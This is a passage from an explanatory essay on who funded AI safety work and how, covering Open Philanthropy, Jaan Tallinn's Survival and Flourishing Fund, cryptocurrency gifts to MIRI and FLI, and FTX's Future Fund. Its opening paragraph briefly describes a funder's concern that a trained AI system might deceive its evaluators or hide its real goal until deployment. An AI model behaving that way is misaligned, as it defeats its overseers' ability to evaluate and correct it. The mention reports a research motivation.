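Beckstead and Bergal explained the concern behind these choices. People who train a powerful system by rewarding behaviour they approve of may not understand a complex task well enough to reward the right behaviour. The system could also learn to deceive its evaluators, or it could behave well in training and then pursue a different goal in a new situation, either because it had learned the wrong goal or because it had been hiding its real one.

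Applicants submitted two to five pages describing the project's steps, the result they hoped for, and how that result would help with these failures. Staff assessed proposals in two stages and sometimes held interviews. Successful applicants had to report every six months. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $14.5 million, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. At the standard maximum of $1 million, that would fund at least 15 projects.

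The call and a $10.7 million grant to Redwood totalled $25 million. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about that much for all technical AI safety work in 2022. The estimate looks a little low, since Open Philanthropy made other technical grants that year. Cotra also noted that the amount was considerably larger than in the several years before, even though fewer full-time-equivalent staff worked on such grants. A few large decisions and one open call affected the total more than the number of staff did, but Cotra thought the programme could readily double with more people.

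Early in 2022, Open Philanthropy as a whole planned to expand. Karnofsky and Berger reported over $400 million in grants across all causes for 2021. They aimed to roughly double that in 2022 and triple it by 2025, which implies about $800 million and then $1.2 billion. They also wanted to hire more than 30 people in 2022 and over 100 within four years.

Open Philanthropy hired 38 new staff, as planned, but its grants reached only about $650 million. It changed its plans partway through the year when share prices fell, and later paused most new longtermist commitments while it raised its funding bar. Even the original plan would not necessarily have doubled AI funding, because it tentatively allocated $500 million to GiveWell's charities alone for 2022. Open Philanthropy cut that allocation to $350 million. AI grants rose from the recorded $64 million to about $72 million, a small part of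 the overall increase.

### One funder's influence on the field

Critics objected that a single organisation had too much say over what AI safety meant. The alignment call shows how this could happen without anyone dictating results. Applicants had to explain how their work would address failures chosen by Open Philanthropy's staff, who promised to examine the explanations critically. A researcher who thought the main danger lay elsewhere had little reason to apply. Although Beckstead and Bergal said their account of the risks might not represent Open Philanthropy as a whole, they had still shaped the selection.

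Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues made a broader version of this criticism in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They studied online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce one another. In their account, forums and career advisers bring in people who already find the field's arguments persuasive, and some of those people then produce research and forecasts that make the arguments look stronger to the next newcomers. The study does not compare AI safety with a similar field that had many funders, so it does not show how much of this culture the money created.

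Open Philanthropy also funded recruitment. In 2022 it spent over $70 million on "effective altruism community growth" with a longtermist focus, about as much as it spent on AI itself, and the AI totals don't include this money. The grants included $3 million to market 80,000 Hours, $3.1 million for organisers of university groups and $2 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. A student could discover the subject through one of these groups, train in the research programme MATS and then take a job at Redwood, and Open Philanthropy helped to pay for each step.

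Such a path can select for agreement, even if everyone on it is sincere. It also gives people a reason to keep quiet, since anyone who publicly criticizes the main funder may need its money later. It is impossible to tell from published criticism how many people held back, but this incentive makes the absence of open complaints from grantees weak evidence that they were content.

The same concern extends to government. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2.87 million to train one cohort of fellows and place them full-time in organisations working on AI or biosecurity policy. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported on another programme backed by Open Philanthropy, in which the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Bordelon that this network was drawing policymakers'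 attention away from present harms such as discrimination and towards speculative catastrophes, and that the rules it favoured could benefit leading AI companies.

In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy credited grantees with contributing to Britain's AI Safety Summit and the American executive order on AI. A fellow's presence in an office does not prove that the fellow changed a policy, but supporters and critics largely agree that the money bought influence. They disagree about whether a private donor should have that influence and whether catastrophic risk deserved the attention.

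### Personal ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy's leaders were also close to people at the companies whose technology they worried about. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Daniela Amodei, by then married to Karnofsky, became its president, and Moskovitz was among its first investors.

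Karnofsky oversaw the longtermist grants from 2021, including those for AI, while holding a financial interest in both companies through his marriage. Many of those grants paid for research or policy work that could affect the companies' prospects. He had stopped doing significant work on grants by April 2024, when he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. On leaving, he said that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions.

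After the move, one critic argued that the conflict of interest was more alarming in someone who influenced national policy, because few people stood to lose more from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky accepted that he could not claim to be impartial, but said that he would pause AI development if the choice were his, and that the policies he advocated would probably lower the value of the shares, if they had any effect. He joined Anthropic in early 2025.

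These ties do not prove that any grant was improper. Disclosure let outsiders take the conflict into account, but they still could not tell which grants Open Philanthropy would have made without the conflict. Conflicts were also harder to avoid because the field was small, and people who knew enough to judge alignment research in 2017 often worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, or lived with someone who did. If there had been several large funders, a grantmaker with a conflict could more easily have left a decision to someone else.

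### Who else would have paid, and for what

Open Philanthropy's defenders point out that it did not push other donors aside. Berger and Oehlsen recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few philanthropists worked on AI safety when it began in 2015. Before 2022 the other regular grantmakers were too small to replace it. If Open Philanthropy had given less to reduce its share, the field would probably have been smaller, because nobody else was offering CHAI five years of funding or CSET $55 million.

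This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy gave too much, but a weaker one to the complaint about which projects it chose, since an indispensable funder can still neglect good work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this problem in 2025, when it said that it and Good Ventures made up a concentrated share of the field's philanthropy and asked new donors to correct their blind spots. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable.

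Berger and Oehlsen also argued that Open Philanthropy had deliberately funded people who disagreed with it and with one another. Its grants to MIRI before the boom are a convincing example, since its own staff had doubts about MIRI's research. Later, it funded both a group that found language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens and RAND researchers who found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. In a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, it gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged them.

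These cases count against the idea that grantees had to repeat an official line. But the disagreements were mostly about how large the catastrophic risks were and how to reduce them. Critics who thought the whole subject distracted from present harms would have found little to apply for in the programme. A funder may reasonably limit its own grants in this way, but Open Philanthropy supplied over nine tenths of the main grantmakers' money from 2019 to 2021, so it came close to setting that limit for the whole field.

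Depending on Open Philanthropy was also a practical risk for grantees. Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that many of them wanted no more than a minority of their money from any one source, and it sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to help them achieve this. Policy groups had another reason to diversify, because a think tank's funders affect whom it can persuade. In 2020, MIRI got about 60 per cent of its budget from Open Philanthropy. It became less dependent the following year, when cryptocurrency donors gave it almost $20 million.

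## Cryptocurrency fortunes: Jaan Tallinn, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute

Before FTX began making grants in 2022, the largest gifts to AI safety from outside Open Philanthropy came from cryptocurrency holders. Jaan Tallinn gave every year and tied his minimum annual giving to the price of ether. Other donors made single gifts in May 2021, when ether was close to its highest price up to then, which left MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with far more money than they were used to spending.

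### Tallinn's pledge

Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, made a public commitment for the five years from 2020 to 2024. Each year he would give at least the value of 20,000 ether, at the lowest price ether reached that year:

minimum for the year = 20,000 × lowest price of ether in that year

The lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, so the minimum was 20,000 × $718.11 = $14.4 million. Tallinn gave $22 million. He counted "endpoint grants", which go to organisations that do the work themselves, although the $22 million includes $1.9 million for groups that pass on at least some of their money.

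| Year | Lowest ether price | Minimum ($ million) | Given ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $110 | about 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | 14.4 | 22 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | 19.9 | 23 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | 23.8 | 44 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | 42.0 | 51 |
| Total | | about 102 | about 144 |

The minimum for 2020 is an estimate based on the market low that March. *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* is consistent with this estimate. It gives no price but reports that Tallinn gave about twice the minimum.

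Using the lowest price made the pledge cautious. At the November 2021 peak, 20,000 ether were worth $96 million, more than six times that year's minimum. The rule also delayed the effect of the boom, because ether's lowest price in 2021 came at the very start of January, before most of the rise. Ether fell steeply in 2022, but *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* still reported a higher minimum than for 2021. Recipients were therefore better protected from the crash than if Tallinn had promised a share of his current wealth. However, a return to the prices of March 2020 would have cut the minimum to about $2 million.

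The link between asset prices and grants is clearer for Tallinn than for any other donor of the period. His pledged minimum rose about nineteenfold between 2020 and 2024, entirely because the price of ether did, while his actual giving rose about twelvefold. He exceeded the minimum every year, and in 2023 he gave almost twice as much as he had promised, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*. The price of ether was therefore not the only influence on his giving. For example, he was also an early investor in Anthropic, and the pledge did not take those shares into account.

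The pledge covered all of Tallinn's philanthropy, not just AI safety. Asked about an earlier grant for longevity research, he replied that extending human life mattered less to him than preventing the end of civilisation, but that he was happy to support both because they did not compete much for talent. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes most of his money, also go to causes other than AI safety. Longterm Wiki lists the fund's totals as $5 million for 2020, $20 million for 2021 and $16 million for 2022. McAleese counted less than half of the 2022 money as AI safety funding.

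### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

Tallinn did not build up a large staff to choose grants. SFF instead recruits a few outside advisers for each round, whom it calls recommenders, and combines their judgements with software. The method is called the S-process, short for "simulation process". In the two rounds of 2021 it worked roughly as follows:

1. Tallinn chose six recommenders. He looked for a variety of views and a mix of new and returning people, and left part of the choice to chance.
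2. The recommenders read the applications and declared their conflicts of interest. Recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but could not give it money.
3. For each applicant, each recommender entered a curve showing how much good every further dollar would do. Three numbers fixed the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between.
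4. The recommenders met several times, mainly to discuss applicants on whom they disagreed, and adjusted their curves until a deadline.
5. The funders decided how far to defer to each recommender, and thus how much money each would direct.
6. The software took turns on the recommenders' behalf. At each turn it put $1,000 where that recommender's curves showed the most value, given what all of them had already allocated.
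7. The funders could adjust the results before paying the grants.

A small example shows why the turns matter. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $200,000, and the software allocates the money in steps of $100,000. The table shows how much each recommender values an applicant's first and second $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana, first | Ana, second | Ben, first | Ben, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
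| Research group | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Training course | 5 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Forecasting project | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Ana gives her first $100,000 to the research group, which she values at 9, and Ben gives his to the training course, which he values at 7. On her second turn, Ana gives the research group another $100,000 (6) because she places less value on a second $100,000 for the course (4) or a first for the forecasting project (4). Ben then chooses the forecasting project (6) over more money for the course (5). The research group ends up with $200,000 and the other two with $100,000 each.

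If the two opinions were averaged, the course's first $100,000 would score 6 and its second 4.5, the forecasting project's first would score 5, and the research group's first would score 4.5 and its second 3. Out of $400,000, the course would then get $200,000, and the forecasting project and the research group would get $100,000 each. Under the S-process, the research group gets $200,000, even though Ben thinks it is worthless.

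SFF intended this. When it announced the results of the year's first round, SFF (2021) explained that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. This suits a field in which experts disagree about what will work, and it allows a strange idea to be funded even when most recommenders are sceptical. But a single enthusiast can also fund something the others consider harmful. In that round, each recommender could veto SFF's official endorsement of a grant, but the funders could still make the grant.

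The curves also gave applicants a reason to ask for too much. By default, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. For an applicant that could use at most $100,000, that value had halved by the time it had received $50,000. For an equally good applicant that could use $1 million, it had fallen by only 5 per cent at $50,000, so the software would keep giving that applicant money for much longer. Recommenders could change the curve's shape to correct for this, but they did not fully do so.

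### Who received the money

SFF expected to distribute $9 million to $10 million in the first round of 2021 and $8 million to $12 million in the second. The published recommendations total $9.8 million and $9.6 million respectively. Tallinn supplied about 95 per cent of the total. The rest came from the Casey and Family Foundation and from Jed McCaleb, who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency as a co-founder of Ripple and Stellar.

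The grants went to a wide range of projects. David Krueger's research group at Cambridge received $1 million, and Andrew Critch's work at CHAI received $898,000. Recommendations in the second round included $591,000 for GovAI, $542,000 for Ought and $130,000 for AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together to work on research projects (SFF, 2021). The two rounds also funded work on feeding people after a global disaster, an institute that promotes new cities with their own laws, and a European foundation interested in preserving people at low temperatures after death. Recipients that plainly worked on AI safety got about $5 million, or a quarter of the total. The true share was higher, because broader organisations such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which received $2.1 million, spent part of their money on AI.

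SFF had no formal connection with effective altruism, but most of the money in the second round went to organisations that openly belonged to the movement. Tallinn's giving made AI safety groups less dependent on Open Philanthropy's judgement, though they remained in or close to the effective altruism community.

Some recommenders belonged to organisations that were applying for grants. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, was a recommender in the first round of 2021, when AI Impacts received $303,000. Oliver Habryka was a recommender in both rounds and led the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong, which received $1.06 million in the first. His organisation, by then called Lightcone Infrastructure, received another $880,000 in the second. The conflict-of-interest rule barred recommenders from directing money to their own groups, and there is no sign that either of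 them broke it. Still, the colleagues who decided on those grants were working closely with an interested party, and Open Philanthropy had much the same problem.

In 2021 the recommenders had more money than they could easily give away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, recalled seeing few great opportunities when he was a recommender that year. Any one of the six would have returned a substantial part of the money if allocating it alone. Together they spent almost all of it because each found different projects worth supporting. An applicant who seemed clearly better than nothing to one recommender therefore had a good chance of a grant. Tallinn expected that the S-process alone could not handle the sums his pledge would require if ether kept its price.

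This is better evidence of a funding overhang than Todd's estimates of committed capital, because it concerns money that a donor was ready to give within weeks. The overhang lasted only a few years. When SFF next invited Mowshowitz, for the 2024 round, he found many good opportunities. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) called SFF's money "ridiculously contested", although he was giving more than twice as much as in 2021.

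### Speculation grants

An S-process round takes months, and some applicants cannot wait. In 2022 SFF began to offer faster funding through a form of regranting, in which a funder gives outside people a budget and lets them choose the grants. SFF selected about 20 volunteers with a combined budget of about $4 million, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. That January, one of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, invited applications for the $200,000 that Tallinn had let him distribute (Aaronson, 2022, *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*).

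A volunteer, or "speculator", could approve a grant as little as a week after the request. The next S-process round then judged the grant in retrospect, and SFF adjusted the speculator's budget to match. SFF explains this with an imaginary speculator called Alice, who starts with $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute:

1. SFF pays the institute and reduces Alice's budget to $150,000.
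2. In the next round, recommenders value the grant by comparison with the best dollar that anyone gives in that round. They decide that Alice's $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent at that highest standard.
3. Tallinn decides how much to add to all the speculators' budgets together. In the example, he chooses three times the total value of their grants.
4. Alice's budget rises by 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, to $249,000.

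Alice never owns the money. Her budget only records how much SFF plans to listen to her, and if she is also a recommender, SFF ignores her opinion of her own grant. With the same multiplier, her budget recovers in full from a $50,000 grant if the grant is valued at only about $17,000. A lower multiplier raises the value required, and Tallinn can shrink the scheme by adding back less than the speculators have spent.

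SFF subtracts the original $50,000 grant from the amount recommended for the Beta Institute in the next round. If the recommendation is $120,000, SFF pays another $70,000. If it is only $30,000, the institute gets nothing more but keeps the original grant.

These rules reward speculators for finding good projects early, but also for guessing what the next recommenders will like, which may discourage grants that most of the field would find odd. Speculators can still ignore this incentive and spend their budgets on personal favourites. The early grants were varied. SFF's list totals about $1.7 million, including $340,000 for the Language Model Safety Fund, $100,000 for Roman Yampolskiy's laboratory at the University of Louisville, and $190,000 for schools, camps and charities, most of which teach mathematics or science.

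The scheme continued after the boom ended. By February 2025, SFF had about 40 speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million, all of it from Tallinn. Speculation grants had begun as a way to get funding without waiting for the main round, but they had also become the usual route into that round, because applicants needed one to be sure of consideration.

### The 2021 gifts to MIRI

MIRI received two cryptocurrency gifts in May 2021 and announced them in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. The larger came from an anonymous investor who had given MIRI about $1 million in ether in 2017. This time the donor gave 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of MakerDAO, a project that issues a digital coin meant to keep a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829.

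The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift each year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025.

Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and a co-founder of Ethereum, made the other gift unexpectedly, the day before the announcement. He sent 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, and set no limit on how much of it MIRI could spend each year. Buterin had already given MIRI more than $1 million, including support for its 2017 fundraiser.

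The two gifts totaled almost $20 million, more than 30 times what MIRI had raised in its last public appeal and about three years of its normal spending. If a lack of money had been holding MIRI back, its research should have expanded over the next two years.

### Why MIRI did not grow

MIRI's annual expenses fell by 30 per cent, from $7.7 million in 2020, before the gifts, to $5.4 million in 2022, when it had had more than a year to use the money. Those were its highest and lowest annual expenses between 2019 and 2023, according to MIRI (2024).

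The donor's spending limit does not explain this. For 2021 MIRI could draw on about $4.4 million from Open Philanthropy, $2.5 million from the anonymous gift and $4.4 million from Buterin. The total of about $11.3 million, which excludes its reserves and other donations, was well above its expenses in any of the five years.

MIRI had run out of research that its leaders believed in. In 2017 it had begun an ambitious search for new foundations for building AI systems that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which modern neural networks learn. Five months before the gifts, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI was not short of money even before the $20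 million arrived. In a summary, MIRI (2020) described its finances as good and said it would not run a fundraiser that winter.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its views, many of them very pessimistic. It kept some support for its older programmes, but its team working on the theory of reasoning agents stayed the same size, and MIRI later acknowledged that it had made no effort to expand it. Its leaders were willing to fund promising ideas elsewhere if nobody else was paying for them, and MIRI helped to set up a shared office for other groups, including Redwood Research. Some of its wealth may therefore have benefited other organisations' work.

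MIRI's income jumped just after its main research programme had failed, which makes it a good test of whether money alone produces growth. Money was not enough in this case. But MIRI is only one organisation, and an unusual one. It wanted researchers who fitted what it called its "far more unusual and constrained research niches", and it often directed other applicants to Redwood. A group with a research plan it trusted and less demanding hiring standards might have hired as fast as its budget allowed.

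The money let MIRI go six years without a public fundraiser and change its purpose in 2023 without first persuading donors to fund the change. Its leaders had concluded that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so they turned to informing the public and policymakers and to arguing for an international halt to the development of AI smarter than humans. This might have disappointed donors who gave in 2021 to support alignment research, though those who trusted MIRI to decide what was most useful had less reason to complain. At the end of 2024, MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

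MIRI next appealed to the public in December 2025, seeking $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and another $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF. MIRI suggested that weak cryptocurrency markets may have held back donors who had been generous in earlier booms. Soon afterwards an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, so MIRI again got most of its new money from very few people.

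### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

The gift to FLI, made in a cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu, was many times larger. Shiba Inu's creators had sent Buterin half of all the tokens, without his asking, to attract attention. After the price soared in May 2021, he decided to get rid of his holding. He gave part of it to FLI and other charities and destroyed most of the rest.

Buterin gave another part of the tokens to a fund for COVID-19 relief in India, during the deadliest weeks of the country's epidemic. At the quoted price, that gift was worth more than $1 billion, which was more than his gift to FLI. COVID-19 clearly prompted the gift to India but had no such obvious connection with the gift to FLI, though both depended on the same jump in the token's price.

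FLI's tokens had a nominal value of $665.8 million, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. A large sale brings in less than its nominal value because it drives the price down. Some automated exchanges set prices by a fixed rule. They hold a pool of tokens and a pool of dollars, and keep the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose an exchange holds 1 million tokens and $1 million, which makes the price $1. If a charity sells it another 1 million tokens, the token pool doubles, so the dollar pool must halve. The charity gets $500,000 for tokens with a nominal value of $1 million, and the price drops to 25 cents.

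FLI did much better than this, realising roughly $500 million, about three quarters of the nominal value. In a March 2026 statement, Buterin recalled expecting that FLI could sell only $10 million to $25 million worth of tokens.

If Buterin had been right about the market, his gift would have been comparable to Musk's earlier $10 million, large for the field but not extraordinary. Instead it was the biggest donation to an AI safety organisation in the boom. Its size is weak evidence of how much he thought the cause deserved, because nobody had compared FLI with other uses of half a billion dollars and chosen it.

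### What the Shiba Inu money paid for

In July 2021 FLI announced a multi-year, $25 million grant programme for work on reducing existential risk. This is probably the $25 million that McAleese's chart lists as a separate gift. If so, the money was part of Buterin's donation.

The programme included the Vitalik Buterin fellowships for research on what FLI calls AI existential safety. A doctoral fellow received tuition and fees for up to five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. Postdoctoral fellows received $80,000 a year. The fellowships helped students who wanted to work on catastrophic risk but whose supervisors had no money for it, and they offered an alternative to Open Philanthropy's doctoral awards. However, they could use only a tiny part of the gift, since a hundred doctoral stipends would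 cost $4 million a year.

FLI also transferred money to other organisations in 2022, so its spending that year is a poor guide to how much research it funded. In 2024, an ordinary year, FLI spent about $17 million, according to its *Finances*. Grants to other organisations made up 49 per cent of this (about $8 million), staff 20 per cent, contractors and professional fees 13 per cent, and media and outreach 11 per cent. The AI safety grants that McAleese counted for FLI that year equal about 1 per cent of what the tokens had raised.

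New donors gave FLI only $85,000 in 2024, and it covered the rest of its spending from its endowment. FLI describes Buterin's gift as partly an endowment that helps to guarantee its independence. Had FLI kept all $500 million from the tokens, the money would have covered almost 30 years of spending at the 2024 rate, even without interest. Spending slowly makes sense for an organisation that wants to last, but it is harder to defend if the organisation's leaders think that AI may cause a catastrophe within a few years, unless they expect better opportunities to spend the money to arise soon.

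### Buterin's objection and FLI's independence

Buterin's statement of March 2026 also objected to FLI's turn to politics. FLI had spent its early money mainly on research grants and bringing scientists together. Later it put more effort into campaigning and regulation, and in March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Anyone who gave in 2021 to support research could fairly regard this as a different project. FLI's supporters could answer that AI had changed too, and that MIRI, which began with pure research, reached a similar conclusion about politics in 2023.

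FLI says that its donors do not decide its positions. It calls Buterin's gift unconditional and says he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions, which its board and staff make. It names one exception, Tallinn, who has sat on the board since FLI was founded. FLI also refuses donations from large technology companies and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

This independence leaves the donor with less control. The investor who gave MIRI its MKR tokens controlled how fast it could spend them, but Buterin attached no conditions to his gift to FLI. By the time he objected, FLI had long since sold his tokens and no longer needed his support.

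## FTX money: the Future Fund and the investment in Anthropic

The Future Fund, part of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, made hundreds of grants in 2022, including tens of millions of dollars for AI projects. Bankman-Fried's companies also paid about $500 million for shares in Anthropic, the Amodeis' AI company. The shares cost about 15 times as much as all the AI grants, so any total for FTX's support of AI safety depends mostly on whether it includes the shares.

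### The launch of the Future Fund

The Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022. Bankman-Fried provided most of the foundation's money, and his business associates Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. Nick Beckstead, who had managed Open Philanthropy's technical AI staff until 2021, was the chief executive. His initial team was Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had helped found effective altruism. Avital Balwit had joined by June.

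In the launch announcement, the team said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought up to $1 billion was possible in principle. Nash (2022) wrote in *EA Updates for April 2022* that $100 million would put the fund on a similar level to Open Philanthropy. The amount was roughly comparable to Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants, but Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes was several times larger.

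The fund's interests included AI, biological catastrophes, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. It particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. This makes sense for a donor with more money than good projects, because an excellent project that can't use more than $100,000 does little to reduce the surplus.

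The team's main goal for 2022 was to test ways of giving away money on a large scale, and it moved faster than some applicants' institutions could. Staff at three University of California campuses had to ask in the announcement's public comments for basic facts such as the foundation's legal name and charitable status. The Irvine campus could not confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity, and without proof it could not accept the fund's 10 per cent limit on university overheads.

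### Regranting

The fund's most distinctive method was regranting. It set aside more than $100 million for outside regrantors, about 25 times the initial combined budget for Tallinn's speculation grants. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, announced a first group of 21 people. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Another 50 or more people had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form, and the fund gave some deference to their recommendations.

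Regrantors had six months to use their budgets. They had to find projects themselves and deal with the recipients, and the fund discouraged them from supporting organisations that effective altruist funders already knew well. The fund's staff then checked each proposal, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. The fund paid recipients directly. In one case, staff took less than 24 hours to approve $175,000 for a law student who had to choose between a job at a law firm and work on biosecurity policy.

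The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the payment depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself. This created much the same incentives as the rules for speculation grants.

By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth $31 million, less than a third of the money available. More than half of the regrantors had made none, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) judged regranting the most promising of their methods. They would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, but they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantors. Regrantors therefore seem to have been more useful for finding projects than for backing ideas that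 the fund's own staff would have turned down.

The people who designed the programme made this assessment early, when few projects had produced results. They had partly randomised who received a budget and who received only the form, which could have allowed a fairer comparison of the two groups' grants. They planned a more systematic review for October, and FTX collapsed the following month. In 2023 the funding platform Manifund started a regranting programme of about $2 million and credited the Future Fund with pioneering the model, though Tallinn's speculators had begun inviting applications a month earlier.

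### The open call

The open call ran for three weeks, until 21 March 2022, and attracted more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69 of them, or about 4 per cent. Applications that closely matched its priorities were accepted much more often, but the low overall rate is evidence against the idea that anyone could get the money.

Initial reviewers scored each application out of ten. About a fifth of applications, or 340, scored at least six, and the fund accepted 18 per cent of these. These higher-scoring applications accounted for about 61 of the 69 grants, and the remaining 1,360 or so accounted for about eight. Staff still spent much of their time debating borderline cases, and the process took about twice as long as they had hoped.

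Beckstead and his colleagues had wanted the call to attract capable founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already in the movement or working in the fund's areas of interest. One reader of the June update objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a fundable proposal. If that reader was right, the call was a poor measure of how many outsiders might have been willing to work on AI safety.

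The emphasis on scale also led some applicants to request tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at once, but the fund wanted projects that could start small and grow after showing some success. It decided not to run another open call in the following months.

### The June figures

The fund's staff also made grants to projects they had found themselves. They had made only 25 such grants by mid-June, but these accounted for more than half of the money. The largest included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own longtermist grants, and about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

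| Route | All grants and investments | Total ($ million) | AI grants | AI total ($ million) | AI's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 | 19% |
| Staff-led | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 | 7% |
| All | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 | 15% |

The money columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. They include some investments, such as $10 million in HelixNano, a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine.

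AI received 29 per cent of the grants but only 15 per cent of the money. The average AI grant was about $260,000, less than half the average for other grants. Regrantors gave AI much higher priority than the staff did in their own grants, and supplied more than half of its funding. Biosecurity and effective altruism both received more than AI, with $34 million going to effective altruism. Some of that $34 million probably helped AI safety indirectly, by recruiting students or paying for shared offices, but the amount is unknown.

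### What the AI grants bought

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5 million | Building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | Alignment theory in the mathematics department, with students and collaborators |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1 million | A researcher and an assistant for three years, on AI policy and skilled immigration |
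| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | A nine-week summer course for up to 100 students |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | Repeating a 2016 survey of when experts expected AI to outperform people |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Prizes for detecting hidden behaviour in neural networks |
| Andi Peng | $42,600 | Salary and computing for alignment research |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | AI safety research |
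| Robustness prizes | $30,000 | Awards for papers on making vision systems harder to fool |

All of these were regrants except Levine's, which came through the open call. They totaled about $8.4 million. Ought's grant was by far the largest, at more than nine times what SFF had recommended for Ought in the second round of 2021. It paid for Elicit, which was a useful product and also an experiment in supervising AI, since it applied Ought's idea of splitting hard tasks into steps that people can check.

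Levine's grant was a rare success for the open call as a way to find new people. The fund named it as its notable AI alignment example of a project the fund might not otherwise have considered. The grant also gave several people a chance to work on alignment at a university where they could teach others.

Among the smaller grants, regrantors gave more than 20 students between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer study and research, mostly in AI safety. At full enrolment, ML Safety Scholars would cost $4,900 per student. Such grants let people try the field cheaply but did not provide lasting jobs. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), the fund also gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center.

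### Why later totals are higher

McAleese counts $32 million in AI grants from the fund through August. By September the fund had committed more than $160 million across all causes. In June it had expected to make another $25 million in grants soon, bringing the overall total to $157 million, which would explain most of the increase since then. Regrantors could also keep spending until the end of September.

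The AI total is harder to explain, because it rose by $12 million while the overall total rose by roughly $28 million. If AI had kept its 15 per cent share, it would have received only about $4 million more. The fund may have given more to AI over the summer, but differences in classification probably matter too. The fund put each grant in one category, so a course or forecasting project related to AI could appear under effective altruism or "epistemic institutions". McAleese searched by subject and could reasonably have included some of these in the AI total.

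Published totals also vary because the public grant list changed. One reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship was on the list on 31 August but later disappeared. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry gives a total of only about $100 million for the fund's whole existence, which is less than the fund's own figure for June, so it is probably a rough estimate or leaves out some grants. None of these figures shows how much cash recipients had received when FTX went bankrupt in November.

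### The dispute over free spending

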